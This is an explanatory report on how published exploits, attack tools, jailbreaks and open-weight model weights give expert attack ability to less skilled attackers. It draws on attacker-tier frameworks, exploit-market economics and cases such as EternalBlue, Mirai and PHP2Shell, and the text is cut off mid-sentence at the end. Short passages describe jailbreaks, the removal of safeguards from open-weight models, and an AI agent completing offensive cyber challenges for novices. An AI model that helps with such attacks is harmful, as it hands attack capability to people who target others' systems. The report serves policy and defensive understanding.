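# How public exploits, jailbreaks and open-weight models pass expert attack capability to less skilled attackers

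## Who attacks computer systems, and what does a public release give them?

An exploit is code, or a series of inputs, that uses a software flaw to make a computer do something its owner has not allowed, such as running an outsider's program or giving up its files. Writing one has usually taken expert work. The research organisation RAND studied more than 200 secret flaws from 2002 to 2016 and found that, once someone had discovered a flaw, a fully working exploit took a median of 22 days to develop (Federal Times, *New study on software vulnerabilities could be resource for policymakers*, 2017). Copying an exploit takes minutes. In November 2026, details and sample attack code appeared for a flaw in N-central, which IT contractors use to run their customers' computers remotely, and attacks followed within hours (Arghire, *Hackers Exploit New N-central Zero-Day Hours After PoC Publication*,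 2026). Those attackers did not need to find the flaw or work out how to trigger it, because someone else had done both.

The gap between the two kinds of attacker can be much greater than three weeks of work. DarkSword is a kit that breaks into iPhones by combining several flaws. Compare the Cloud's *Leaked iPhone exploit raises stakes for older Apple devices* reports that several groups had used it since at least November 2025, that Google identified it on 19 March 2026, and that a version then appeared on GitHub, a public code-sharing site. Pazukhin and Avraham (2026) wrote in *Three lessons from DarkSword* that source code of this grade almost never reaches anyone but states and commercial spyware vendors. Allan Liska of the security company Recorded Future told CyberScoop that the leak might "democratize" iPhone exploits, which had been so expensive that they were largely limited to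 nation-states. Whether a leak can do that depends on what else an attack requires besides the exploit.

### The life of a software flaw

In the orderly case, called coordinated disclosure, a researcher who finds a flaw tells the product's maker privately, then publishes after a fix or a deadline. The maker releases a patch, and the flaw receives a public identifier called a CVE (Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures) number. Anyone can then study the flaw, and comparing the software before and after the patch (patch diffing) can show where the mistake was. People then write exploits, and attackers use them.

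React2Shell, a flaw in software that many websites use to build their pages, went through the later stages in about a day. SiliconANGLE reported that the flaw became public as CVE-2025-55182 on 3 December 2025, together with patches, and that working exploit code appeared the next day. The security company CrowdStrike (2026), which followed up leads at more than 80 victims in four days, reported that two China-linked groups attacked within 24 hours of the disclosure. It is unclear from the dates alone whether the two groups used the public code or wrote their own.

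A zero-day is a flaw attackers can use before the software's maker has published a fix or a warning; the name refers to the number of days the maker has had to deal with it. An N-day is a publicly known flaw, usually with a patch available, that remains open on systems nobody has updated. The patch gap is the time between a fix's release and its installation on a given system, so it varies from system to system.

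The same flaw can be a zero-day for its first attackers and an N-day for later ones. Attackers first tried to exploit PHP2Shell, a flaw in the web programming language PHP, on 17 October 2026, four days before the patches came out. *PHP2Shell Exploitation Started Days Before Patches* (Arghire, 2026) reports that mass activity began shortly after the patches and that many servers were running outdated versions. The time to exploit, measured from a flaw's disclosure or patch to the first known attack, was minus four days.

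Researchers sometimes publish exploit code without first notifying the product's maker. An anonymous researcher with the handle "bikini" did this in June 2026 for flaws in at least 15 products, and attackers were already using at least two of the flaws, according to SC Media's *Anonymous researcher dumps zero-day exploits for multiple software products* (2026).

Published code also varies widely in what it can do. A proof of concept (PoC) shows that a flaw can be triggered, and may only crash the program. A working exploit reliably gives an attacker control of a real, vulnerable system or access to its data. Turning a PoC into a working exploit can take little work. Attackers needed only a minor change to turn a tool for detecting a flaw in cPanel, a web-hosting control panel, into an attack tool, according to CrowdStrike research covered in *Attackers weaponise public research within minutes*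 (Lagonsin, 2026).

Many public repositories that claim to hold exploits, though, contain none that work. *Death By 20,000 PoCs* (Peterson, 2026) reports that the security company VulnCheck, which checks new GitHub repositories of this kind, had accepted only about 45% of them in 2026 as of mid-August. Most of the rejects contained no exploit code or were AI-written fakes that did not work. A few would have installed malware on the computer of whoever ran them. Someone who downloads an exploit therefore still needs either the skill to pick a real one or a source they can trust.

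### How attackers are ranked

The Defense Science Board's *Resilient Military Systems and the Advanced Cyber Threat* (2013), written for the US Department of Defense, sorts attackers into six tiers by skill and resources:

- Tier I attackers rely on other people for the malicious code, the means of delivering it and the plan of attack. The usual nickname is "script kiddies".
- Tier II attackers can write their own tools, but for publicly known flaws.
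- Tier III attackers discover and use unknown ones, often to steal company data for sale.
- Tier IV attackers do this in organised, well-funded teams, criminal or state.
- Tier V attackers are states that plant flaws in commercial products during design, manufacture or shipping.
- Tier VI attackers are states that combine all this with spies, physical access and military means, in many operations at once.

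The tiers differ mainly in how attackers get the flaws they exploit. Attackers in the bottom two tiers use known flaws, those in the middle two find new ones, and those in the top two create them. Publishing an exploit for an unpatched flaw gives a Tier I attacker something that took Tier III or IV skill to make. In 2013 the board observed that low-tier attackers can use very sophisticated tools once others have exposed them, and it put the price of an attack toolkit at $40 to $4,000.

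RAND built its scale for a different purpose, to help AI companies judge how well they must guard their models against theft. RAND's *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024) defines five "operational capacity" levels, OC1 to OC5. They rank operations, by the people, time, money and infrastructure that go into each. Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues (2026), in *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, reprint the definitions, which come to this:

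| Level | People | Time | Budget for the operation | Infrastructure and access |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OC1 | One, with limited professional expertise | Several days | Up to $1,000 | None beforehand |
| OC2 | One, broadly capable in security | Several weeks | Up to $10,000 | Personal attack infrastructure |
| OC3 | Ten experienced professionals, or an insider with fewer resources | Several months | Up to $1 million | Major attack infrastructure, or the insider's own access |
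| OC4 | 100, including specialists in spying and physical operations | A year | Up to $10 million | Vast infrastructure, legal cover and other state resources |
| OC5 | 1,000, with expertise years ahead of public knowledge | Years | Up to $1 billion | State infrastructure and access developed over decades |

The budget grows a millionfold from the lowest level to the highest. RAND describes the levels as thresholds on a continuum and acknowledges that they combine several separate factors into one scale. This matters for judging a public release because downloaded code can replace some of the expertise in the second column, but it doesn't provide staff, a budget or legal protection.

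The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models, grades tasks by the experience a person would typically need to solve them. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* (2026) uses four levels: technical non-expert (such as a data analyst with little knowledge of security), apprentice (roughly one to three years in the field), practitioner (three to ten years) and expert (more than ten years). AISI's earlier *Frontier AI Trends Report* (2025) set the boundaries differently, equating apprentice level with less than one year of experience. Because the scale measures only skill, it suits the question of whose expertise an AI model can replace, but it does not account for an attacker's money or organisation.

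Real groups move between capability levels. According to the Defense Science Board, the most capable attackers use the simplest methods that will work, partly to hide among cruder attacks and keep their best techniques secret. States also work through proxies, which gives mid-level groups access to high-tier tools. Under RAND's definitions, the same capable hacking group can mount an OC2 operation against a low-priority target and an OC3 operation against one it cares about more.

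Lagonsin describes a recent case in which a Belarus-linked group modified a public Linux exploit and used it against a Ukrainian government body within a day of the exploit's publication. For that step, the state-linked group behaved much like a Tier II attacker. Public code saves such groups time, and the same release may also give novices an ability they lacked entirely.

### The steps of an attack and the claim to be tested

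Giving an attacker a single rank hides where they are strong and where they are weak. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues make the related point that the techniques in their catalogue are not complete operations, and that a real campaign usually chains several together. *Hacking with AI* (Messieh, 2024), a report for the Atlantic Council think tank, likewise splits the question of whether AI helps hackers by phase of attack and type of attacker. Dividing an attack into six steps is enough to follow what a release changes.

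The attacker or someone else first has to find a flaw and build an exploit for it. The attacker then has to learn who runs the vulnerable version, choose which of them are worth attacking, and deliver the exploit to them. Finally, the attacker has to avoid detection for long enough to use the access, by moving through the network, copying data, demanding a ransom or passing what was learned to an intelligence service.

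DarkSword and the N-central flaw show how much the later steps vary. The N-central flaw let an attacker with no account run code remotely with full administrative privileges, so delivery took little more than reaching an exposed server. DarkSword worked only when someone opened a web page on an iPhone running certain versions of its software. Compare the Cloud reported that its earlier users had planted it on dozens of websites in Ukraine. Someone who downloads the leaked kit gets the first two steps, which were by far the most expensive, but must still lure the right people to a web page and have some use for the contents of their phones.

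The claim to be tested is this: *a public release can make attackers of different tiers equal, or nearly so, on one step of an attack, while leaving them unequal on the others.*

As an invented example, suppose a novice has a 1% chance of producing an exploit and a 10% chance of completing all the remaining steps of an attack, while an expert team's chances are 50% and 80%. An attack succeeds only if every step does, so the chances multiply to 0.1% for the novice and 40% for the team, a 400-fold difference. If someone then publishes a reliable exploit, so that both are certain to have one, the novice's chance rises a hundredfold to 10% and the team's doubles to 80%. The team is still eight times as likely to succeed because it is better at the remaining steps. Uplift is the increase in what a person can do with a tool over what they could do without it, and it is largest when the release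 supplies the step that was holding that person back.

The claim could be false in two ways. The published material may be so hard to use that it does not equalise attackers even at its own step, as with a PoC that only crashes the target. Or the other steps may matter so little that equalising one nearly equalises the whole attack. The second possibility is a serious one in the case of attackers who do not care whom they hit. Someone who tries the same exploit on every exposed server does not have to choose targets carefully and can tolerate being caught on most of them.

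Experiments with AI models give some support to each side. In a randomised trial that AISI commissioned from RAND, 157 people attempted simulated attacks, half of them with 2025 chatbots. Aguirre, van Soest and colleagues (2026), in *Investigating the potential use of frontier AI models for offensive cyberattacks*, found that AI helped novices most with the first questions in each chain, and that almost nobody completed the harder chains with or without it. Most of the estimated gains were too small to distinguish from chance.

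The results were different a month later, when Sperisen, Aguirre and colleagues (2026), in *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices*, gave the same challenges to Claude Code, an AI agent that writes and runs programs itself. It solved each one in under an hour, for less than $20 in total, with prompts that took no real security knowledge to write. An agent of this kind continues from one step to the next. But the target systems were passive and unmonitored, so the experiment could not show whether a novice with an agent would also avoid detection.

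### Three kinds of release

Three kinds of public release can pass expert ability to less skilled attackers. The oldest is exploit code and attack tools. Another is a jailbreak, an input that gets an AI model to give help it was trained or set up to refuse. It gives attackers access to an ability that already exists on the developer's servers. The third is a model's weights, the learned numbers that make it work. Anyone can download, run and modify an open-weight model, so attackers get the ability itself. The three kinds differ in whether anyone can make the release useless afterwards.

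The law professor Peter Swire, in *What Should be Hidden and Open in Computer Security* (2001), compared a hidden defence to a pit covered with leaves. It may catch the first trespasser, but a survivor can tell everyone where it is. That knowledge becomes worthless once the defender fills in the old pits and digs new ones. Similarly, published exploit code stays online but stops working on each system when the owner installs the patch, so its useful life depends on the patch gap. General attack tools last longer because they can be attached to a new exploit when the old one stops working. Lagonsin mentions an Iran-linked group whose modified public exploit carried 13 such add-on programs for surveying targets, creating accounts and keeping access.

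A developer that runs its model on its own servers can block a jailbreak for every user at once, without waiting for anyone to install an update. It can also monitor use and ban accounts. These measures don't rule out new jailbreaks. AISI found weaknesses in every system it tested, although the expert effort needed differed by a factor of 40 between two models released six months apart.

A developer who releases a model's weights permanently loses these options. AISI points out that users can remove the safeguards and run copies on private machines where nobody monitors them. Defenders can still patch the flaws such a model finds one at a time, but unlike an exploit, the model remains useful to attackers after each patch because they can use it on the next flaw.

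## How does a release turn expert work into something others can reuse?

Attackers can hit thousands of machines within days of a software maker announcing a flaw. Several people usually share the work that leads to these attacks, and when one of them releases a finished part, the next person doesn't need to know how to do it.

| What now exists | Who usually makes it | What the next user no longer needs |
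|---|---|---|
| Advisory or patch | The software's maker, often with the researcher who found the flaw | The skill to find an unknown flaw |
| Crash PoC | A researcher who reads the advisory or compares the old and new versions | The skill to locate the mistake in the code and work out which input triggers it |
| Reliable exploit | A specialist exploit developer | The skill to turn a crash into control, on machines that differ from one another |
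| Module in an attack toolkit | The toolkit's maintainers or sellers | Programming, since the toolkit has menus and ready-made programs to run on the victim's machine |
| Mass scanner or botnet (a network of hijacked computers) | Someone who joins the module to a program that tries every address it can reach | The ability to find and choose targets |

Turning a crash into a reliable exploit is often the hardest step. An input that the program handles wrongly is enough to crash it, but to take control, an attacker may also have to account for differences between machines, such as configuration and memory layout.

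Criminals nevertheless treat a public crash PoC as a sign that a working exploit will follow. Allodi (2017), in *Economic Factors of Vulnerability Trade and Exploitation*, describes a seller on a Russian criminal forum who asked $3,000 for an exploit for a known Windows flaw. The forum's administrators blocked the sale, explaining that a crash PoC was already out, so the exploit would be public too, "if not today, tomorrow".

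Swire observed that attackers who make money from a technique have reason to keep it secret, while those who want recognition have reason to publish it. Swire also noted that a technique shared with a few friends may leak. *Attributing Hacks* (Liu, Smola and colleagues, 2016) describes a typical pattern in which skilled hackers keep an exploit to themselves while vulnerable websites are plentiful, then sell it or publish it for the reputation. Toolkits then incorporate it, and less skilled attackers cause a second wave of infections among the remaining vulnerable sites. The paper gives this pattern as background to a statistical method and does not measure how often it happens.

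### Scripts and the people who run them

*Windows of Vulnerability* (Arbaugh, Fithen and McHugh, 2000) divides the life of a flaw into birth, discovery, disclosure, correction, publicity, scripting and death. It uses "scripting" for any simplification, including written instructions, that lets people with little or no skill exploit the flaw. Correction, publicity and scripting can happen in any order after disclosure, and some flaws are never scripted.

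They then counted confirmed intrusions from 1996 to 1999 for the three flaws with the most incidents in the files of the CERT Coordination Center, which collects reports of computer break-ins. One was in phf, a small directory program that came with popular web servers. A researcher published the flaw on 5 February 1996, and fixes followed within weeks. The first known script to exploit it appeared in June. Reported intrusions rose sharply only in August, six months after disclosure, and continued until November 1998.

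The phf script seems to have made a large difference even though the attack was easy without it. The attack took a single web request, and search engines could find the vulnerable servers. The flaw let an attacker run any command, but the script only downloaded the server's password file, and most of the reported incidents involved nothing more. Arbaugh and colleagues took this as support for the view that "script kiddies" ran the script without understanding it.

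The other two flaws followed a similar course. A flaw in IMAP, a system for reading email on a server, became public on 2 March 1997, and a script followed on 1 May. In July 1998, an anonymous poster released the details of a second IMAP flaw and a script on the same day, six days after the developers had announced a fix. Some attackers scanned blocks of several million machines for vulnerable mail servers. Attackers took almost two months after disclosure to automate attacks on the last flaw, in BIND, which translates internet names into numerical addresses. Successful attacks lasted only about six months, probably because administrators looked after these servers more carefully.

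In all three cases, patches were available at least a month before the targets reported intrusions. Arbaugh and colleagues concluded that automation, not disclosure alone, set off the widespread attacks, though they granted that nobody can script an attack on a flaw before someone discloses it. *A Trend Analysis of Exploitations* (Browne, Arbaugh and colleagues, 2000) found that a single formula could describe how reports accumulated over time in all three cases.

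The three flaws were the most heavily attacked in the files, so they cannot show how often a script is released but hardly used. Reporting was also voluntary, so the counts partly reflect administrators' interest in a flaw at the time.

A script passes on a procedure without the understanding behind it. In Swire's example, if step 23 fails, a script kiddie may have no idea what went wrong, while an expert might easily find a way around the problem. A successful attack therefore spreads further when targets are alike. If thousands of systems run the same software in the same way, one script may work on all of them, but if each needs skilled adjustment, the script's users will mostly fail. Security specialists Swire interviewed for his 2001 paper told him that knowledge of attacks often spread surprisingly slowly.

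### Why mass attackers keep their old exploits

*The Work-Averse Cyberattacker Model* (Allodi, Massacci and Williams, 2021) assumes that attackers will not build a new exploit while an old one still gives satisfactory results. Much security advice assumes instead that attackers will use any flaw they can, so owners must fix every severe one. The model covers "mass attackers", who target large numbers of possibly low-value machines, and leaves out the specialised groups that pursue a few chosen targets.

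Suppose an attacker's current exploit works on a fraction θ of N machines, and owners patch at a rate λ. After time t, N × θ × e^(−λt) machines are still vulnerable. Allodi and colleagues cite research showing that it may take more than six months to patch 90% of vulnerable systems. If it takes six months, the number of vulnerable machines halves about every 55 days.

Keeping an old exploit going costs little, since software can disguise it from antivirus programs in minutes. A new exploit has a large fixed cost, C, which the attacker must pay before earning anything from it. The best time to switch comes out as:

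T = (1/δ) × ln[C/r − (δ/(λ + δ)) × M]

Here r is the revenue per machine, δ is the rate at which the attacker discounts future income, and M is the number of machines the new exploit would affect that the old one doesn't. C/r is roughly the number of machines the attacker must infect to pay for the new exploit. The delay grows with C/r and shrinks as M increases.

Three predictions follow:

- Mass attackers will use only one exploit per version of a program, because a second flaw in the same version adds no new machines (M = 0).
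- They will mostly choose flaws that are easy to exploit reliably, because C is lower.
- They will adopt new exploits slowly. With discount rates of 1% to 20%, the authors estimate a delay of at least 100 to 400 days.

They tested these predictions on records from the security company Symantec covering more than a million computers for up to three years each. The records contained 1,573 distinct attack signatures, the patterns security software uses to recognise an attack. The researchers paired successive attacks on similar machines and noted whether the later one used the same flaw, a different flaw in the same version of the program, or a flaw in another version. This gave 2,324,500 observations.

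For every type of software, attackers most often reused the same flaw. Among attacks 1,000 days apart, about 20% still used the same exploit. New flaws overtook old ones only after about 800 days. An earlier version of the study, Allodi, Massacci and Williams's *The Work-Averse Cyber Attacker Model*, estimated that complete turnover takes three to four years.

The prediction of one exploit per version held for browser plug-ins. For server software, the difference was too small to be sure of. For Internet Explorer, the result was the opposite of the prediction, with second flaws in the same version more common than flaws in other versions. A single pair of flaws caused this. Their public exploits were nearly the same code, rearranged and with different variable names, so the second took almost no work to make. This exception fits the explanation well, because attackers added a second exploit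 where C was close to zero.

The test is weaker on other points. The regression coefficients had the signs the model predicted, but the regression explained only about 10% of the variation in how many machines were attacked. The data date from July 2013 or earlier and come only from Symantec's customers. Allodi and colleagues acknowledge that a shortage of exploit writers, or difficulty finding suppliers, could produce the same slow turnover. They think a shortage is unlikely because several sellers compete in criminal markets, but they could not rule it out.

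Which explanation is right matters little for judging a public release, because free, reliable code removes the cost of development and also gets around a shortage of developers. In the model, as C falls to zero, the work-averse attacker loses the reason to wait and becomes the attacker assumed in ordinary security advice, who can use any flaw at any time. Slow adoption therefore results from expensive exploits and may not last if they become cheap.

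### What a criminal market charged for exploits

Attackers who cannot write an exploit can buy one. To study this trade, Allodi joined a Russian forum he calls RuMarket, a market for some of the best-known attack tools of its time. After the Russian authorities arrested a prominent member in 2013, the forum expelled inactive users, and Allodi needed more than six months of activity on related forums to get back in. In advertisements from July 2010 to April 2017, he found 89 exploits for 57 flaws, sold in 38 packages. The table gives prices per package and the time between a flaw's publication and when an exploit for it first appeared on the market.

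| Type of package | Packages | Average price | Median age of new exploits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standalone exploit | 26 | $2,973 | 75 days |
| Malware with an exploit built in | 6 | $1,735 | 185 days (one exploit) |
| Exploit kit, rented for about three weeks | 6 | $694 | 294 days |

The median new exploit was 93 days old. New exploits for any one software company's products typically came about six months apart, which agrees with the slow turnover in the Symantec data. But sellers were getting faster, as the age of new exploits fell by roughly 30% a year.

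Sellers also reused exploits. Of the 83 that Allodi could date, 28 had appeared on the market before, and three-quarters of reappearances came within about six months of the first sale. Some exploits moved from standalone packages into malware or kits. One Adobe Flash exploit appeared in three standalone packages before a kit included it. Allodi suggests there may be an "exploit chain" in which kit operators pick the most reliable standalone exploits for large-scale use.

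Exploit kits cover every step from selecting and redirecting web traffic to installing malware on the victim's computer, according to *Underground Economics for Vulnerability Risk* (Allodi, 2018). Someone who buys a standalone exploit must still arrange its delivery, whereas someone who rents a kit mostly needs malware to install and a way to make money from the infected machines. This suggests that a release can equalise attackers on more than one step, although the extra steps come from a service that somebody has to keep running, not from the exploit itself.

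Cheaper exploits were also more likely to appear in mass attacks. The odds roughly halved when the price of a package doubled, and roughly doubled when the number of replies to the advertisement doubled. These are correlations in one market. Expensive exploits may have gone to buyers with only a few targets, whose attacks would not show up in Symantec's data on mass attacks. Allodi could see advertisements and replies, but not how many copies each seller sold.

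### When is an exploit worth using?

A simple formula brings these costs together. A profit-seeking attacker uses an exploit if:

N × s × v − c > F

N is the number of vulnerable systems the attacker can reach, s is the share of attacks that succeed, and v is the value of each success. The running cost, c, covers things like servers, and F is the cost of writing, buying or copying the exploit.

The following numbers are invented. Suppose v is $100 and c is $2,000. Developing the exploit costs an expert $10,000 and a less skilled group $50,000. A public release cuts F to $500 for both, which covers the time needed to get the code running.

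| Situation | N | s | Gain before paying F | Expert | Less skilled group |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No release | 20,000 | 1% | $18,000 | Attacks | Does not attack |
| Release | 20,000 | 1% | $18,000 | Attacks | Attacks |
| Release, 90% of systems patched | 2,000 | 1% | $0 | Does not attack | Does not attack |
| Release of a fragile exploit | 20,000 | 0.1% | $0 | Does not attack | Does not attack |

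The release also makes an attack worthwhile for longer. An expert who has to pay $10,000 needs more than 12,000 open systems to make the attack worthwhile, but anyone with the published code needs only a little over 2,500. If owners patch 90% of systems in six months, as in the earlier calculation, the number still open falls below 12,000 after about 40 days and below 2,500 after about 165, so the release keeps the attack worthwhile for about four more months.

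Cheaper code can also lead attackers to develop new exploits instead of keeping old ones. Suppose the expert already has an exploit that works on 15,000 of the 20,000 systems. A new one would add the other 5,000, which are together worth $3,000 after running costs. The expert would lose money if development cost $10,000, but would make $2,500 if it cost $500.

Attackers can also reduce F by buying an exploit. At RuMarket's average price of about $3,000 for a standalone exploit, the less skilled group would still come out $15,000 ahead. A free release therefore changes less for criminals who already have access to such a market than for people without the contacts or reputation to get in. An AI model that could write exploits on request would also lower F, including for flaws with no exploit published or for sale.

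### What the formula leaves out

The formula leaves out competition between attackers. A release gives everyone the same code, and an attacker who takes over a machine may lock out the rest. If ten groups divided the 20,000 systems equally, each would reach 2,000 and none would make a profit. At most seven groups could profit from an equal split. Competition limits what criminals earn, but it doesn't protect the victims, and it rewards whoever attacks first.

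The formula also leaves out the risk of arrest. A 1% chance of a punishment that an attacker would pay $2 million to avoid amounts to an expected cost of $20,000, more than the entire gain in the example. Criminals appear to take this risk into account. Allodi notes that Russian malware writers are known to spare computers in former Soviet countries to avoid attracting the attention of local authorities. A group that is safe from prosecution may therefore use a release that an equally skilled group at risk of arrest would not.

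Some attackers are not after money, so Allodi and colleagues let "revenue" include admiration on hacker forums. For a teenager who defaces websites to impress friends, the main obstacle may be the time it takes to get an exploit working, and free code can cut that from months to an evening.

Spies also differ from mass attackers in that they may want only one target. Suppose an intelligence service values one ministry's files at $1 million, has a 50% chance of getting them and would spend $100,000 on the operation. It would attack at any F below $400,000. Cutting the cost of the exploit from $50,000 to $500 would save money and perhaps time, but the service would have attacked anyway.

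## What happened after well-known exploits and attack tools became public?

Publishing an exploit can make it almost free to use, but the results vary widely. Four well-documented cases ranged from a worldwide outbreak within a month of release to millions of attempted attacks, almost all of which seem to have failed.

### EternalBlue, 2017

EternalBlue is an exploit for a flaw in the part of Windows that shares files and printers over a network. It gave attackers full control of any vulnerable computer they could reach, without needing a password or a click from the user. The US National Security Agency (NSA) had it first. Former officials told the Washington Post that the agency used it for more than five years and that early on it could crash the target computer (Nakashima and Timberg, *NSA officials worried about the day its potent hacking tool would get loose*, 2017).

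On 14 April 2017, a group calling itself the Shadow Brokers published several NSA tools, including EternalBlue, which exploited a flaw Microsoft had patched on 14 March. The release also included a backdoor called DoublePulsar, which keeps a way into the machine open, and a menu-driven program for running the exploits. Outsiders therefore received finished tools that specialists had already made reliable.

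Unknown people began using it almost at once. A week after the release, the security company BinaryEdge found DoublePulsar on more than 100,000 machines. Ordinary criminals were using it by 2 May, and perhaps as early as 24 April, when the security company Proofpoint thinks a campaign called Adylkuzz started. The campaign used infected computers to generate cryptocurrency and blocked the flawed Windows service to keep rival attackers out.

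WannaCry appeared on 12 May, 28 days after the release and 59 days after the patch. It was ransomware, which encrypts a victim's files and demands payment. Its makers had combined EternalBlue with code that searched for more vulnerable machines, which made it a worm, a program that spreads by itself. By Europol's count, it hit more than 200,000 computers in about 150 countries within days. The National Audit Office found that it disrupted at least 81 of England's 236 health service trusts. The US and British governments attributed it to North Korea.

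NotPetya followed on 27 June, 74 days after the release. The attackers, whom the same governments identified as Russian military intelligence, broke into the company behind M.E.Doc, an accounting program that many Ukrainian businesses used, and distributed NotPetya as an update to the program. Inside a network, it spread using two leaked NSA exploits, one of them EternalBlue, and a tool that collected passwords from memory. The stolen passwords let it into computers that had the patch. A White House assessment put the damage at $10 billion.

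The worst early damage thus came from states that already had capable hackers. The release let them catch up with a government that had better exploits. At least one other government may have partly caught up before the release, since the security company Symantec later found that a China-linked group had been using related NSA tools as early as March 2016.

The leak gave the attackers only part of what they needed. NotPetya's authors had to find their own way into M.E.Doc. WannaCry's authors had a powerful exploit but handled the extortion badly. Most victims paid into the same few bitcoin wallets, so the operators could not easily tell who had paid, and they collected only about $140,000. Their program also tried to contact an unregistered web address before running and stopped if it got an answer. The researcher Marcus Hutchins registered the address on the first day, which halted most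 of the spread.

Criminals with more modest aims made more money. By January 2018, Proofpoint had counted 526,000 Windows machines in Smominru, a cryptocurrency-mining botnet that spread with EternalBlue. It estimated that the botnet's operators had made between $2.8 million and $3.6 million. That is at least 20 times what WannaCry's operators earned. Smominru's operators did not have to choose victims, negotiate with them or know who they were.

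### The Mirai source code, 2016

Mirai is a program that takes over cameras, video recorders and home routers by trying a list of factory-set passwords. Its operators then carry out a distributed denial-of-service (DDoS) attack by ordering all the devices to send traffic to one target until it can no longer respond. The first people able to do this with Mirai were three American men in their early twenties, who later pleaded guilty to creating it.

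Antonakakis, April and colleagues (2017), in *Understanding the Mirai Botnet*, reconstructed the botnet's first seven months from scans that reached unused internet addresses, decoy devices and the commands its operators sent. Mirai infected about 65,000 devices in its first 20 hours in August 2016, then levelled off at between 200,000 and 300,000. In September it directed 623 gigabits of traffic per second at the website of the security journalist Brian Krebs, one of the largest attacks recorded until then.

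On 30 September, one of the three published the source code on a hacker forum. He later admitted that he wanted an innocent explanation for having the code if the police found it on his computer. Other people could now change the password list, point the devices at their own control servers and start a separate botnet. Antonakakis and colleagues identified 33 groups of control servers that shared no infrastructure. Over five months they recorded more than 15,000 attack commands against about 5,000 targets, many of them connected with computer games.

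On 21 October 2016, 21 days after the Mirai botnet's source code was released, attackers used a variant to overwhelm Dyn, a company that helped browsers find the sites of Twitter, Netflix and many others. They had been trying to knock Sony's PlayStation gaming network offline, but they also disrupted access to much of the web. One of them, a minor at the time, later pleaded guilty in the US.

The new users had trouble controlling their attacks and expanding their botnets. They were all competing for the same devices, so the release multiplied the number of operators much more than the number of infected machines. The total reached about 600,000 in late November, after one operator added an exploit for a router flaw that someone else had published earlier that month. That operator also crashed the routers of about 900,000 Deutsche Telekom customers, apparently by accident. The crashes brought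 the operator no benefit and drew the attention of the German police. By February 2017, the total had fallen to around 100,000.

### React2Shell, 2025

Before 3 December 2025, the only person known to be able to exploit React2Shell was Lachlan Davidson, the researcher who had reported it four days earlier. Once the patches came out, anyone could see from them where to look for the flaw.

Amazon saw China-linked groups trying to exploit the flaw within hours, before any working public code was available. Many of the first attempts used public proof-of-concept exploits that could not have worked on a real server. One unidentified attacker spent 52 minutes troubleshooting a failing exploit, sending 116 requests and changing the input between attempts. Few script kiddies could do this.

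Working code appeared on 4 December and removed the need for such work. By the next day, criminals were installing cryptocurrency miners, according to Google, and a ransomware group was also using the flaw. The consultancy S-RM, which investigated one of the ransomware cases, found that the attackers encrypted the server less than a minute after getting in. They did not steal data or move to other computers on the network. An expert extortion group would normally do both, because a company can often restore a single server from a backup.

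The number of systems attackers took over is uncertain. Microsoft had identified several hundred compromised machines by mid-December. The security company Beelzebub found a control server where one group's own statistics listed 59,128 successes among 91,505 systems scanned, or about 65%. The group may have exaggerated, and it also used an older flaw, but a success rate anywhere near that would be very high for a mass attack.

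### PHP2Shell, 2026

PHP2Shell is a pair of flaws in PHP, which runs a large share of the world's websites. According to the PHP Foundation's account, summarised in *PHP says AI review of critical bugs first sparked alarm in August* (Greig, 2026), the first sign of one flaw came in a 2024 security audit. Nobody then knew how to use that flaw to run code on a server, and the small security team could not agree on a fix that would not break other software. A review by AI companies in August 2026 made the matter urgent. By October, the researchers who had reported the flaws had an attack that worked on at least one common type of web server.

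The PHP security team planned to publish the patches on Thursday 22 October. *What the PHP2Shell rumors got wrong, from inside the PHP security team* (Daubois, 2026), written by a member of the team, describes how news of the flaws leaked on 20 October. An anonymous post appeared on the forum Hacker News, followed by a screenshot of the researchers' exploit tool and a short video of it in use. The security company watchTowr then confirmed that the flaws were real, and the PHP team moved the release forward by a day.

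People still disagree about who was at fault for the broken embargo. *PHP Foundation Says Chainguard Broke Security Embargo Ahead of Emergency Patches* (Gooding, 2026) reported that the PHP Foundation blamed Chainguard, a company that supplies pre-secured software, for shipping fixes early. Chainguard's chief executive replied that there had been reports of attacks, but Barnes (2026) found this unconvincing in *Chainguard Broke the php2shell Embargo*. A forum user also admitted breaking the embargo without knowing it existed, according to Tom's Hardware's *Devastated forum user who accidentally broke the PHP news embargo comes clean* (2026).

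The leak gave attackers less than people feared, because it consisted mainly of images and rumours rather than the exploit itself. Daubois judged that the rumours were right about the severity but wrong about most of the details, including the setting people were recommending as a stopgap. For a day, the leak may have misled defenders more than it helped attackers.

By 22 October, the internet company Cloudflare had nevertheless counted millions of attempts, while *PHP2Shell 'more complicated than expected to exploit', BSI says* (Constantin, 2026) reported that, according to German, Dutch and Japanese officials, none had worked. Amazon traced the earliest attempts to 17 October, before the leak, and nobody has publicly explained how those attackers knew about the flaw. *Mirai Botnet Operators Join PHP2Shell Attacks as ASLR Bypass Exploits Emerge* (Kovacs, 2026) reported that operators of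 botnets descended from Mirai had joined in by 23 October. Attackers were still using the Mirai code with new flaws ten years after its release.

Most of these attackers faced address space layout randomisation (ASLR), a standard protection that puts the parts of a program at unpredictable places in memory each time it starts. An exploit that relies on a fixed location therefore fails. In *Reports of PHP bug exploitation attempts grow* (Greig, 2026), Spencer McIntyre of the security company VulnCheck said that many of the PoCs in use were "garbage and nonfunctional". The better ones worked only in laboratories or on servers with unusual settings. VulnCheck had found a way around ASLR, but McIntyre said it was far from trivial and knew of no other public or commercial exploit that could do the same.

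Unskilled attackers did get a list of targets. Hutchins, who had stopped WannaCry, told Greig that someone had built a scanner that could identify vulnerable servers remotely, and that several groups had probably compiled lists to use as soon as a full exploit appeared. Choosing targets thus became easy before exploiting them did, the reverse of the usual order.

The security companies Sophos and Palo Alto Networks each withdrew an early report of a break-in. According to SC Media UK's *PHP2Shell exploitation confirmed, but mass attacks remain elusive*, the best evidence of success as of 26 October came from Adel Karimi of the AI company Perplexity. Attackers had gained control of Karimi's decoy servers 35 times, but Karimi had set them up to be easy to exploit. GreyNoise's *PHP2SHELL Activity 2026* (2026), a running count from the company's decoys, listed 209,276 attempts by 28 October and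 two successes, both that morning and from the same address. These counts do not give a true success rate, because an attempt could succeed only on a decoy that ran a vulnerable version.

Meanwhile, a more careful attacker had succeeded. On 25 October, the Israeli security company Dream observed a suspected China-linked group that had taken full control of 25 firewalls, the devices that filter traffic into a network. The Hacker News' *PHP2Shell Attack Roots 25 Servers, Breaches U.S. Government-Affiliated Network* (2026) traces how the group chose them:

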